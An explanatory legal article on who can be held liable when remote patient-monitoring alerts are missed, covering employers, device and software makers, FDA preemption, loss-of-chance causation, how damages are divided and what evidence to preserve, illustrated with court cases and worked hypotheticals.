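A clinician who reads every alert correctly can still be sued because a monitor failed or a manager assigned no one to check an inbox. The patient can often also sue the employer, the device maker or the software company. Several of them may be liable for the same injury, and in most states the jury then assigns each a percentage of the fault.

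### Employers

An employer must pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If a clinic's nurse leaves an urgent alert unopened for two days, the patient can sue the clinic without proving that it hired or trained the nurse badly. The nurse is liable too, but the clinic usually has more insurance. The rule would not cover an off-duty nurse who looks at a neighbor's watch and says the reading is fine, because that is not part of the job.

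Some clinics pay an outside company to watch their monitors. Employers are not usually liable for independent contractors, but courts often make an exception if the clinic led the patient to think the contractor's staff were its own. A technician who tells the patient "I'm calling from your cardiology clinic" gives them good reason to think so. If the employer is a federal agency such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, the patient sues the United States instead of the clinician.

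An employer can also be negligent in its own right. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a hospital must maintain safe and adequate equipment, select competent physicians, oversee everyone who practices medicine there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. Many other states recognize some version of these duties for hospitals, but it is less clear how far they extend to small practices.

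This kind of claim suits the hypothetical stroke case, in which the alert went unread because the person who usually read the alerts was on leave. The patient would struggle to show that any one employee was careless, but she could argue that the clinic itself was careless to run a monitoring service that depended on one person.

Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026*, a legal guide by the law firm Jones Walker, warns that institutions may be liable for how they select AI, put it into use, train staff and oversee it. Examples would be choosing alert software that nobody has tested on similar patients, not teaching nurses how the software closes alerts, and ignoring repeated missed deadlines.

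The guide also describes advice on responsible AI that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued with an industry coalition in September 2025. The advice covers governance, safety reporting and bias, among other topics. It is not binding, though Chambers says many expect it to serve as a de facto standard. A large hospital with no way for staff to report AI errors should expect a patient's expert to cite the advice. A three-doctor practice could reasonably reply that the advice relies on committees the practice does not have.

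### Three ways a monitor can be defective

Product liability is a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product or an inadequate warning. It seldom applies to clinics, because courts usually regard them as providing a service rather than selling the device.

Suppose a woman who has been fainting wears a heart-monitoring patch for 14 days. On day 9 it stops sending recordings, and on day 10 she has a dangerous rhythm that nobody sees. Her claim against the maker depends on why the patch stopped.

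She has a manufacturing defect claim if the factory soldered the antenna badly, so that her patch differed from the maker's design. In most states the maker is liable for such a defect even if it inspected its products carefully, a rule called strict liability. She still has to prove that the antenna was faulty, so her lawyer needs the patch. Patients often mail patches back to the maker, which may erase and reuse the electronics, so a clinic that suspects a fault should keep the patch or ask the maker in writing to preserve it.

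She has a design defect claim if her patch worked as designed but the design was unsafe, for example because every patch stops sending recordings after a set number. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Others weigh its risks against its benefits, and often want evidence that a safer design was possible at a reasonable cost. Her expert might propose a patch that notifies the clinic when it reaches the limit and keeps sending the most dangerous rhythms.

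Even if battery life justifies a limit, she has a warning claim if the maker did not explain the limit. Strict liability and negligence are almost the same here, because both depend on whether the maker gave a reasonable warning.

In *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), a warning letter to the maker of the Zio AT heart monitor patch, the FDA said the device could transmit only 100 patient-triggered events and 500 automatically detected events. After that, it stopped sending the patient's data for review. The labeling did not tell doctors or patients about the limit. Reports showed a small alert as the device neared the limit but did not explain what the alert meant.

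According to the letter, the company had known of complaints about the limit since at least 2019, and the complaints included two deaths. An FDA inspection record describes a patient who lost consciousness during 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia. The device reported the episode a week later, and the company's investigation found that the device had reached its limit.

A limit like this affects the sickest patients most. For example, a patient with 25 detected episodes a day would send 350 in two weeks and stay under the limit, but someone with 60 a day would reach the limit of 500 on the ninth day and go without monitoring for the rest of the period.

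iRhythm told the FDA that the limit was a design limitation and not a failure to meet specifications. That answer would help against a manufacturing claim, but it concedes the main fact behind a design or warning claim. The company also said it notified providers as the limit approached and offered a replacement patch. The FDA replied that doctors needed to understand the limit beforehand. A warning letter states the agency's view, and a court would have to decide for itself whether the device was defective. The company later obtained clearance for updates to the Zio AT, according to Medical Device Network's *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning*.

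The letter is also relevant to clinics. The FDA had cleared the device for patients who did not need real-time monitoring, but the company mentioned "high-risk patients" in its marketing. A hospital that relied on the marketing without reading the clearance might share the blame for choosing the wrong monitor.

Some failures do not fit neatly into any category of defect. Philips and its subsidiary Braemar run a heart-monitoring service in which technicians review recordings from a patch. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* explains that between July 2022 and July 2024 the software did not route some recordings properly, so no technician reviewed them. An FDA recall entry says an analysis step had been disabled and gives the cause as "use error". Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* reports 109 injuries and two deaths linked to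 the problem.

If someone at the company switched off the step by mistake, the patient's simplest claim is that the company ran the service negligently, because she would not need to prove that the software was defective. Philips said it did not plan to contact patients directly, and offered to reanalyze recordings when clinicians asked. A clinic that received the notice and never asked for a reanalysis could therefore also face a claim.

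Before suing, the patient also has to identify the right company. For example, Philips has offered its monitoring software with the BioSticker, a wearable chest sensor made by BioIntelliSense.

### Whom the maker has to warn

Makers normally have to warn the people who use their products. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescribed product meets this duty by warning the prescriber, who knows the patient and can judge which risks matter.

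Suppose the patch's manual tells cardiologists that transmission stops after 500 events. If the woman's cardiologist never tells her, her warning claim against the maker will probably fail, and she will have to sue the cardiologist instead. If the manual omits the limit, the doctrine does not protect the maker. The FDA objected to the Zio AT partly because its labeling did not inform physicians of such a limit.

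She must still prove that a better warning would have changed what the cardiologist did. If he testifies that he already knew about the limit, or would have prescribed the patch anyway, her claim against the maker fails. If she is suing him too, he has an obvious reason to say that a proper warning would have changed his mind, and the maker's lawyer will point that out.

A few courts recognize exceptions, such as those for mass vaccination and contraceptives. New Jersey's Supreme Court added another in 1999 for prescription products advertised directly to consumers. A lawyer might try to apply it to a glucose sensor that the patient first saw advertised on television.

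When a device is sold without a prescription, the maker has to warn the buyer in words the buyer can understand. Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 2 glucose sensor requires a prescription in the United States, but in 2024 Dexcom's Stelo became the first glucose sensor the FDA cleared for sale without one. A warning that would be adequate in a technical manual for doctors may be useless to a Stelo buyer who never sees the manual.

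A doctor's recommendation to buy a watch is not a prescription, because the patient could have bought the watch anyway. The maker still has to warn the patient. The doctor should also explain any limit that affects the watch's planned use, such as long gaps between rhythm checks.

Chambers suggests that the doctrine may protect AI developers when clinicians independently evaluate the software's output. That makes sense when the software displays a full heart tracing next to its conclusion, but much less sense when it gives only a risk score that the doctor cannot check. Because the doctrine concerns warnings, it does not excuse a manufacturing defect. Its effect on design claims varies, because some states bar strict liability for the design of certain prescription products if the warnings were adequate.

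### Why full FDA approval protects a maker

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state-law claims. A federal statute bars states from setting requirements for medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The US Supreme Court applied this statute in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case about a balloon catheter, and held that state claims such as negligence and strict liability count as state requirements, according to Winston & Strawn's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express Preemption*.

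The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, in which the maker must give the agency evidence that the device is safe and effective. The FDA then approves a particular design and label, and the maker needs permission for any change that affects safety. A jury that found the design defective would in effect require a different one.

Most devices that the FDA reviews take an easier route, 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that this review did not block a patient's claims because it focused on equivalence, not safety. The Zio AT was a cleared device, so preemption would probably not protect its maker.

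The usual argument for preemption is that the FDA considers everyone a device might help, while a jury sees only the person it injured. But a fault may appear only after approval, during years of ordinary use. Preemption can also leave an injured patient able to sue only the doctor or clinic, although it does not make either of them more negligent.

A patient can still bring a "parallel" claim, which relies on a state-law duty that matches a federal requirement and adds nothing to it. For example, if the FDA-approved process requires the factory to test the seal on every defibrillator and the factory skips the test, a claim based on the state-law duty to build products properly adds no new requirement. But a patient cannot sue solely because the maker misled the FDA, since only federal law creates the duty to be honest with the agency.

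Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder* shows how specific a parallel claim has to be. In *Wieder v. Advanced Bionics*, decided in New York in March 2026, a family alleged that a child's cochlear implant failed because fluid had leaked into it. They cited hand-applied sealant, a recall, and a study showing a high failure rate. The federal judge dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because the complaint did not identify a specific federal rule that the manufacturer had broken. The family named one later, but the judge refused to consider it because it came too late.

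The design claim failed too. The judge accepted that New York law might allow a claim that a maker failed to report injuries to the FDA. But the family undermined their own claim by alleging that the agency received "multitudes" of reports. Three negligence claims survived, along with related claims for loss of services, because the maker had not argued that federal law preempted them.

Reed Smith, which writes from the defense side, argues that the claim about the sealant should fail in any case because the FDA had reviewed the process. That seems too broad, because approval of a process does not show that the workers followed it when they made this child's implant.

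Other rulings from 2026 were mixed. A Kentucky judge dismissed claims over a heart valve (Mealey's, *Judge Agrees To Dismiss Suit Claiming FDA-Approved Trifecta Heart Valve Failed*, 2026). A Texas judge dismissed a suit over a death linked to a heart device but gave the family 28 days to amend it (Mealey's, *Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective Heart Device Caused Death, Allows Amendment*, 2026). A Maryland judge let most of a case about a spinal cord stimulator continue (Mealey's, *Defective Spinal Cord Device Case Survives Motion To Dismiss*, 2026). Preemption does not necessarily make a family's claim hopeless, but the family needs a lawyer who can find the violated requirement early.

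### A defibrillator, a watch and a ring

| Product | FDA review | Does preemption protect the maker? | Whom the maker must warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Premarket approval | Largely, except from parallel claims | Usually the doctor |
| Watch function that detects irregular rhythms | Clearance or a similar review | Generally not | The wearer |
| Wellness ring | None | No | The wearer |

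If an implanted defibrillator stops transmitting because of its approved design, the patient probably cannot sue the maker over that design, but she may have a claim if the maker did not build the device to the approved specifications. Her lawyer should also check the bedside transmitter and the clinic's software, which the FDA may have reviewed separately. Makers have brought loop recorders to market through 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval, so a patient with a faulty loop recorder may be able to bring claims that a patient with a faulty defibrillator cannot.

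The first version of Apple's irregular rhythm notification went through a third route, called de novo, which is for products of low or moderate risk that have no equivalent on the market. Courts will probably treat de novo products much like cleared ones, though a maker could argue that the special conditions the FDA attaches to de novo products are federal requirements.

Even without preemption, a wearer would find it hard to prove that the watch's design was defective. If the algorithm in the Apple Heart Study had required four irregular samples instead of five, it would have caught more atrial fibrillation but also sent more false alerts. A wearer who sued after a stroke would need an expert to show that the four-sample rule would have caught his atrial fibrillation and been a better choice for wearers in general.

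The FDA has not reviewed the wellness ring, so its maker cannot claim preemption. If a man with pneumonia stays home because his ring shows a normal oxygen level, the maker will say that it sold the ring for fitness and told buyers not to use it for medical decisions. That defense is fairly strong if the warning was clear, and weaker if the maker's advertisements suggested the ring could catch illness early. If a doctor relied on the ring's reading when telling the man to stay home, the maker will blame the doctor, with some justification.

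### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

Software companies often argue that they only supply information and that the doctor makes the medical decision. Alabama's Supreme Court largely accepted that argument in 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (available on FindLaw).

Joshua Sampson's father had died of a congenital heart defect at 56, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. In August 2015 Sampson, who was 29, visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, that two family doctors owned and ran under a license from HeartWise. The staff gave him tests that included an electrocardiogram and a limited heart ultrasound, then sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas. Employees there entered them into the company's software, which labeled the results "normal" or "abnormal".

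The report listed the ultrasound measurements as normal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that the company did not receive the ultrasound images and that nobody had interpreted them before Sampson died. The report also listed the electrocardiogram as normal, but that doctor had read it himself.

In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and, according to his mother, told him essentially that he had a clean bill of health. Seventeen days later he collapsed at home and died. An autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease in which the heart muscle thickens.

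His widow sued, and the trial court ruled against her on everything without a trial. The Supreme Court restored part of her case.

| Claim | Against | Supreme Court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | HeartWise | Claim fails |
| Negligence | Clinic and doctors | Claim continues |
| Fraud | HeartWise | Claim continues |
| Fraud | Clinic | Claim fails |

The widow argued that HeartWise owed her husband a duty of care because an error in its report could foreseeably hurt a patient. The court accepted that such harm was foreseeable, but also considered what the company had agreed to do. Under the license, HeartWise supplied the software, entered the data and returned a report, while the clinic made the final decisions about patients' care. The doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing disease and deciding on a referral.

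The court said HeartWise could have been responsible for entering data wrongly or for inaccurate protocols in its software. The widow had not alleged either problem, and her experts gave no evidence of them. She also had not alleged negligent design in her complaint. Her cardiology expert said the program was meant for people in their fifties, and he criticized the clinic, not HeartWise, for using it on a man of 29.

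The trial court should not have dismissed the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors, who had never asked it to, so those claims continued. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the clinic or doctors had been careless.

The fraud claim against HeartWise continued because there was evidence that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. The clinic's sign and brochures made similar promises, but he saw them only after he arrived for his appointment. A license that leaves medical decisions to doctors may therefore protect a software company from a negligence claim but not from a claim about its advertising.

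The ruling protects home-monitoring companies less than it may seem to. Sampson was tested at a clinic whose staff took the measurements and had the images. A home-monitoring company often receives the heart signal itself and decides which parts a doctor will see. If its software discards a recording of a dangerous rhythm, no doctor can interpret it. That looks like a fault in the software's protocols, and the court treated HeartWise's protocols as the company's own responsibility. The decision also applied Alabama law to a complaint that left out the most promising claims against the company.

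### A software default that delayed monitoring

A patient with evidence of a software fault can do better. In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Virginia law. The case concerned a hospital patient, but a home-monitoring dashboard could easily have the same fault.

Michael Taylor, 25, had sleep apnea and was recovering from gallbladder surgery. At 4:34 p.m. his surgeon used Cerner's software to order continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen. She chose "daily" and "once" from the menus. She didn't realize that "once" moved the start to 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m. The actual start time appeared on a later screen, but this order was the last of 30, and the software let her sign them all without scrolling down. At about 10:30 the next morning she found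 Taylor unresponsive. He suffered brain damage.

The trial judge ruled for Cerner, but the appeals court voted two to one to send the case to a jury. Two experts had identified industry standards for usable software and explained how the screens violated them. A doctor elsewhere had complained in 2009 that the software delayed a patient's medication until the next day, which was evidence that Cerner knew of the danger and should have warned users. Boranian (2022), writing on a blog for defense lawyers, notes in the company's favor that the system displayed the correct time at the confirmation stage.

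Cerner blamed the surgeon, the nurses who missed a 9 a.m. check, and the hospital, which had set the default and allegedly failed to train its doctors. The Fourth Circuit answered that an injury can have several causes, so the patient did not have to rule out other causes. The hospital and the surgeon's employer had already settled. The court decided only that a jury could find Cerner liable, and its unpublished opinion does not bind later courts.

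A similar error could happen in home monitoring if a nurse switched on a low-oxygen alert and the software delayed it until morning without telling her. Her employer might be liable for making the delay the default setting, and the software company for hiding that setting. The patient's lawyer would want screenshots of what the nurse saw, taken before a software update changed the display.

### Whether software is a product

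Strict product liability applies only to products, and courts have often treated software as a service. In 2023, a California state court held that social media platforms were not products, but it let negligence claims against them continue. A federal court in California ruled the same year that some of the platforms' functions were similar enough to physical goods to support product liability claims. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) discuss both decisions in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* and see a shift toward treating software as a product.

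The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after using the company's chatbots. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued its chatbot was software and not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected the company's motion to dismiss. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The ruling let the case proceed and did not find the app defective.

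Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, conclude from such cases that courts now ask whether a particular feature works like a product, rather than whether software in general is one. Their account fits *Garcia*, but it is too early to call this the rule. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is still unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models. McWaters and Stubblefield also see significance in a California court's decision to group several lawsuits as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but that name does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI was still arguing in October 2026 that it cannot be one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A New Jersey bill would settle the question for chatbots by classifying them as products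 (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, a missed alert looks like the basis for a product liability claim, because a threshold that ignores short episodes or a screen that hides the last alert is part of how the software works. A false sentence in an AI summary is harder to classify. The company could call it expression, while the patient's lawyer would say the software's design is defective because it lets the software state an average without checking it against the readings.

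Whether software counts as a product may matter less than the attention to that question suggests. For design and warning defects, many courts ask much the same questions under strict liability as under negligence, and a patient can sue for negligence either way. In March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent in how they designed and operated their platforms. Where software runs on a physical monitor, the patient can often treat the two as one product.

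Lawsuits over AI in medical devices are still at an early stage. Futurism's *Cut Carotids* describes two patients who say they had strokes after sinus surgery in which doctors used an AI-assisted navigation system. One suit alleges that the system was safer before the maker added AI. So far these are only allegations, but if the patients can compare injuries before and after the change, they might be able to use the older version as evidence of a safer design.

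With a general AI assistant, there may be no doctor between the company and the patient. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in which a man alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI could hardly use the learned intermediary doctrine against such a patient. That would be different if he had shown the advice to his own doctor, who could have corrected it.

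### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive classifies software, including AI software, as a product, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. American courts are still debating whether software is a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug & Device Developments of 2025* (2025) includes it among the year's main developments for device makers.

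The directive also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. It gives the example of a health-monitoring service that relies on a product's sensors. If a watch's cloud service failed to pass on a warning, a European patient could therefore treat the service as part of the watch. Information itself is not a product, so parties may still dispute whether the directive covers a wrong sentence in an AI summary.

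Patients have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. The directive makes proving these easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. This could help a patient whose monitor used an algorithm that nobody outside the company can inspect.

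A maker can also be liable for a defect that appears after sale if it was caused by a software update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, while the maker controlled the software. A clinic would still be liable for its own mistakes under national negligence law.

The largest difference from US law may be for implants, because the EU has no equivalent of the *Riegel* rule. In 2015, under the previous directive, the EU's highest court held that a court could treat a pacemaker or defibrillator as defective if it came from a group with a known risk of failure, without proof that the patient's own device had the fault. An American patient with the same approved defibrillator might have to identify the exact federal requirement that the maker broke.

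The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by December 9, 2026. If a country is late, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, though judges should interpret existing national law to fit it as far as they can. The old rules still apply to a watch that a company placed on the market before December 9, 2026, unless a later change is substantial enough to make it count as a new product.

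## Proving causation and dividing damages

A patient who proves that a clinic ignored an alert, or that a device lost one, still has to prove that the mistake caused the injury. This is often the hardest part of a missed-alert claim. Clinics monitor people who are already ill, so the illness alone may explain the harm. The alert may have been false, and treatment might have failed even if it had started the same day.

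In the invented stroke case, an alert for atrial fibrillation sat unread for the nine days before the woman's stroke. Suppose a cardiologist rereads the tracing and confirms the rhythm. Suppose also that a competent clinic would have had a 70% chance of getting her onto a blood thinner in time, and that the drug prevents two thirds of such strokes. Each step is more likely than not to have succeeded, but the chance that both would have is about 47%, which is less than even. If the clinic's chance were 80%, the combined chance would be 53%, so the case could depend on how quickly she would have filled a prescription.

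A recording of a patient getting worse does not prove that faster action would have helped, and some claims fail because the patient's expert does not adequately address that question. Law360's *NJ Panel Backs Doc In Malpractice Case Over Missed Cancer* reports that a New Jersey appeals court threw out a suit over a three-year delay in diagnosis because the expert had not properly alleged that the delay caused harm. Marshall Dennehey's *Matthews v. Hosp. of the Univ. of Penn* describes a Pennsylvania birth-injury case that is closer to home monitoring because it involved heart tracings. A pediatric neurologist testified that diminished tracings and blood flow put the baby at risk of a stroke, but no expert said that the alleged delay in starting a cesarean had caused the injury or made it more likely. The jury found for the defense, and an appeals court let the verdict stand in February 2026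 (Tort Talk, 2026).

### The more-likely-than-not test

Under the traditional test, the patient must show a better than 50% chance that proper care would have prevented the injury. If a patient would probably have died even with proper care, the family usually recovers nothing for the death, however careless the clinic was.

In *Wadsworth v. Sharma* (2022), the Maryland Court of Appeals applied this test to a doctor's failure to act on an abnormal scan. The 2013 scan showed a new lesion on the collarbone of Stephanie Wadsworth, who had already had breast cancer. Her oncologist reviewed it but did not tell her the result or order more tests. In 2016 doctors found that the cancer had spread to the bone, and she died the next year. One expert said that an average patient like her would have lived 80 months after the scan, about two and a half years longer than she did. Her husband argued that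 she lost those years because of the delay. The court ruled against him 5–2 because her chance of surviving the cancer was already below half when the scan was taken.

According to Aziz (2026), the same court objected in an earlier case that loss-of-chance damages compensate "for the possibility that the negligence was a cause of the death". The court thought the legislature should decide whether to allow them. Michigan's legislature has done so in a statute, *Action alleging malpractice; burden of proof*, which bars recovery for a lost opportunity to survive or have a better outcome "unless the opportunity was greater than 50%".

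### States that compensate a lost chance

The loss-of-chance rule compensates a patient for a reduced chance of recovery, even if that chance was never above half. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted it in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), where a doctor's failure to diagnose stomach cancer had cut a man's chance of survival from 37.5% to 5% or less. The court reasoned that even a chance of survival below 50% has value. Oregon followed in 2017, in a case described in ECRI's *Court Recognizes "Loss of a Chance of Recovery"* (2017). The patient said that a hospital and two doctors had not properly followed up his stroke symptoms. The treatment he missed improves the outcome in only a third of cases, so he could not have met the traditional more-likely-than-not test.

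*Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) cites a 2015 survey in which 24 states had adopted some version of the rule, 17 had rejected it and nine had not decided. The count is out of date because it omits Oregon and because North Carolina's supreme court has since left the question to the legislature.

Pennsylvania instead relaxes the proof of causation. If an expert testifies that negligence increased the risk of a harm that then occurred, the jury may decide whether the negligence caused it. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld this approach in *Smith v. Kannarkatt* on October 29, 2026. An oncologist had treated a woman for breast cancer for about a year when she had a rare lymphoma. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence on causation, although an expert had said that the wrong treatment deprived her of a substantially better opportunity for a longer life. The Supreme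 Court agreed that a jury should have heard the case.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a jury may base liability on either factual cause or increased risk (Caffrey, Palumbos and colleagues, 2026, *Pennsylvania Supreme Court to Review Issues Regarding Vicarious Liability and Increased Risk*). The appeal concerns a $182.7 million jury award.

The case for compensating lost chances is particularly strong in home monitoring. A program for advanced heart failure may consist largely of patients with less than a 50% chance of surviving a crisis. Under the traditional test, the clinic could ignore their alerts and rarely have to pay for a death. The main difficulty is finding reliable figures for how much of a chance a patient lost.

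### A worked claim

Suppose a 70-year-old man with advanced heart failure uses a home oxygen sensor. On Friday evening his oxygen falls to a dangerous level. He is breathless that night but does not phone, although the clinic had told him to. A fault in the maker's software delays the alert until late Saturday morning, and the clinic then skips its afternoon check. A nurse opens the alert on Sunday, and the man dies in the hospital. The experts agree that treatment on Saturday would have given him a 40% chance of survival, and that his chance had fallen to 15% by Sunday. Full damages for his death would be $2 million. The figures are illustrative.

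Of 100 such patients treated on Sunday, 85 would die, and 60 of those would have died even if treated on Saturday. The delay therefore caused 25 of the 85 deaths, or 29%. That is less than half, so under the traditional test his family receives nothing.

A Massachusetts jury instruction, *Loss of Chance* (2022), sets out the proportional calculation in five steps. Jurors write down the full damages ($2 million), the chance of survival with proper care (40%) and the chance after the negligence (15%). They then subtract 15% from 40% and multiply the full damages by the resulting 25%, so the family receives $500,000.

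Pressman would instead divide the 25 points by the 85% risk of death, which gives about $588,000. His method is arithmetically sounder, because if all 85 families recovered $500,000, the total would be $42.5 million, but the delay caused 25 deaths worth $50 million. Nearly all courts that use the rule still subtract, and so does the restatement.

The result also depends heavily on the patient's chance of survival before the delay. If the delay had cut a healthier man's chance from 90% to 65%, he would have lost the same 25 percentage points, but the delay would account for 25 of every 35 deaths among such patients, or 71%. His family could then recover the full $2 million under the traditional test.

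In practice, the experts would probably disagree about the 40% and 15% figures. The Massachusetts instruction requires expert testimony based on data that the medical community has analyzed and accepted. It cites a case in which testimony that a tumor had been smaller, and so more treatable, was not enough. A cardiologist's testimony would be inadequate for the same reason if it said only that "earlier is better." The 2023 consensus statement found no direct evidence on response times for implant alerts, so some families will lose even in states that accept the rule.

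### Who pays what

Suppose the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the clinic, 25% to the device maker and 15% to the patient. The table shows how the $500,000 is divided, assuming that the maker can be liable for a lost chance.

| Rule | Clinic pays | Maker pays | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes only its own share | $300,000 | $125,000 | $425,000 |
| The same rule, but the maker is bankrupt | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
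| Joint liability, and the maker is bankrupt | $425,000 | $0 | $425,000 |
| Any negligence by the patient bars the claim | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under joint liability, the family can collect the whole $425,000 from either defendant. A clinic that pays it all can then claim $125,000 from the maker, but that claim is worth little if the maker has no money. Many states limit joint liability to defendants with a large share of the fault. In Pennsylvania and New Jersey the threshold is generally 60%, so the clinic's lawyers in this example would fight hard to keep its share below that.

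Most states reduce damages by the patient's share of the fault and bar the claim only if that share reaches half or, in some states, exceeds half. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still generally bar the claim if the patient's own negligence contributed to the injury at all. In Maryland, this family would lose on both grounds.

The maker might also owe nothing in a state that accepts loss of chance, because courts have generally confined the rule to medical malpractice. Pressman gives the example of a woman who sued the maker of a contraceptive device that had raised her risk of a pelvic disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. She developed the disease but received no damages. If the maker owes nothing in the worked claim, the clinic still owes $300,000 where the jury may assign fault to a company that does not have to pay. Where the jury can divide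 fault only between the clinic and the patient, the 60:15 ratio becomes 80% and 20%, and the clinic owes $400,000.

### Not wearing, charging or reporting

A jury judges the patient by what a reasonable person would have done in his position, so what the clinic told him is important evidence. A patient who leaves his monitor in a drawer after a nurse has explained that it must stay on is more at fault than one who does the same after receiving it by mail with a leaflet.

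Clinics should also expect gaps in the data, which were common in the smartwatch study of heart muscle disease even with daily reminders. If a clinic's dashboard showed that a sensor had sent no data for six days and nobody phoned the patient, the clinic will find it hard to put most of the blame on a flat battery.

A patient's lapse reduces the damages only if it contributed to the injury. If the man in the worked claim had forgotten to charge his sensor on Wednesday, that would not reduce the damages, because the sensor was working on Friday. His failure to phone is more serious, since a call on Friday night might have saved him. His family could answer that low oxygen causes confusion, and that he believed someone was watching his readings.

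Under a 2015 decision that the Massachusetts instruction cites, a negligent doctor remains legally responsible even if the patient later skips a routine check-up, because doctors can foresee that some patients will. A jury might still reduce the award if the clinic had warned the patient that the visit was urgent.

### Working out who knew what, and when

The parties can reconstruct much of a missed-alert case from electronic records. In the worked claim they might show the following.

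| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6:10 p.m. | Sensor measures oxygen saturation of 84% | Sensor and phone |
| Saturday, 8:05–10:50 a.m. | Nurse reviews 31 alerts, none of them his | Clinic's access log |
| Saturday, 11:30 a.m. | Maker's server releases the alert | Maker's transmission log |
| Saturday, 4 p.m. | Nobody signs in for the second check | Clinic's access log |
| Sunday, 9:40 a.m. | Nurse opens the alert | Clinic's access log |

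The transmission log shows that the nurse who worked Saturday morning was not careless, because the alert had not reached the clinic. The sensor's record alone would make her look careless, because the reading was more than 12 hours old when she started work. The 4 p.m. access log is strong evidence against the clinic.

Misreading the time zone can reverse this result. Many servers record Coordinated Universal Time, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter, so the maker's log would show the release at 16:30. A lawyer who mistook that for local time would conclude that the alert arrived half an hour after the skipped check, and that the check would have found nothing.

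Access logs show which account opened a record, but not whether the user read it. If people share a password, the log may not identify who opened the record. An expert can compare the log with phone records and the chart note.

The software version matters because the maker may fix the fault the following week, and a test of the new version would then find nothing wrong. An AI summary is even easier to lose if the software writes a new one each time someone opens the page, because a lawyer looking a year later may not see the text the nurse saw. Suppose Saturday's summary said "average oxygen 94% this week" and omitted the reading of 84%. Only a stored copy would prove the omission, and that proof could shift some of the blame from the nurse to the software company.

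Continuous data can also show that nobody could have helped. If an implant recorded a fatal rhythm starting four minutes before the patient collapsed, an unread alert about a different problem two days earlier may have been unrelated to the death.

### Hindsight

Everyone in the courtroom knows what happened to the patient, so a reading that the nurse saw in a list with dozens of others can seem more important at trial than it did at the time. The patient's lawyer can add to this effect by enlarging the reading on a screen and circling it.

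Knowing the outcome affects doctors' judgments as well as jurors'. In a 1991 *JAMA* study, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases of injury. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. The study is old and did not involve monitoring data, but experts in a malpractice case also know the outcome when they judge the care.

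Before telling an expert what happened, a lawyer can reduce the effect of hindsight by showing the expert all of that day's alerts as the nurse saw them and asking which ones needed action. If the expert picks out the patient's alert, the opinion is much harder to attack. Hindsight can also be unfair to patients. Breathlessness on a Friday night seems an obvious emergency once the jury knows that the man died, but he had probably been breathless many times before.

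### What to preserve

The duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a person or organization can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before one arrives. After a serious injury, a clinic should suspend automatic deletion and keep:

- the original readings and tracings, with any gaps
- transmission and access logs, with their time zones
- the software version, alert thresholds and any recent changes to either
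- the alert or summary exactly as staff saw it, and the rest of that day's queue
- the policy and staff schedule in force at the time
- phone records and messages to and from the patient.

The clinic may control only part of this evidence. It should write promptly to the device maker and the software company, because their retention periods may be short. The patient should keep the device and phone and not reset either one.

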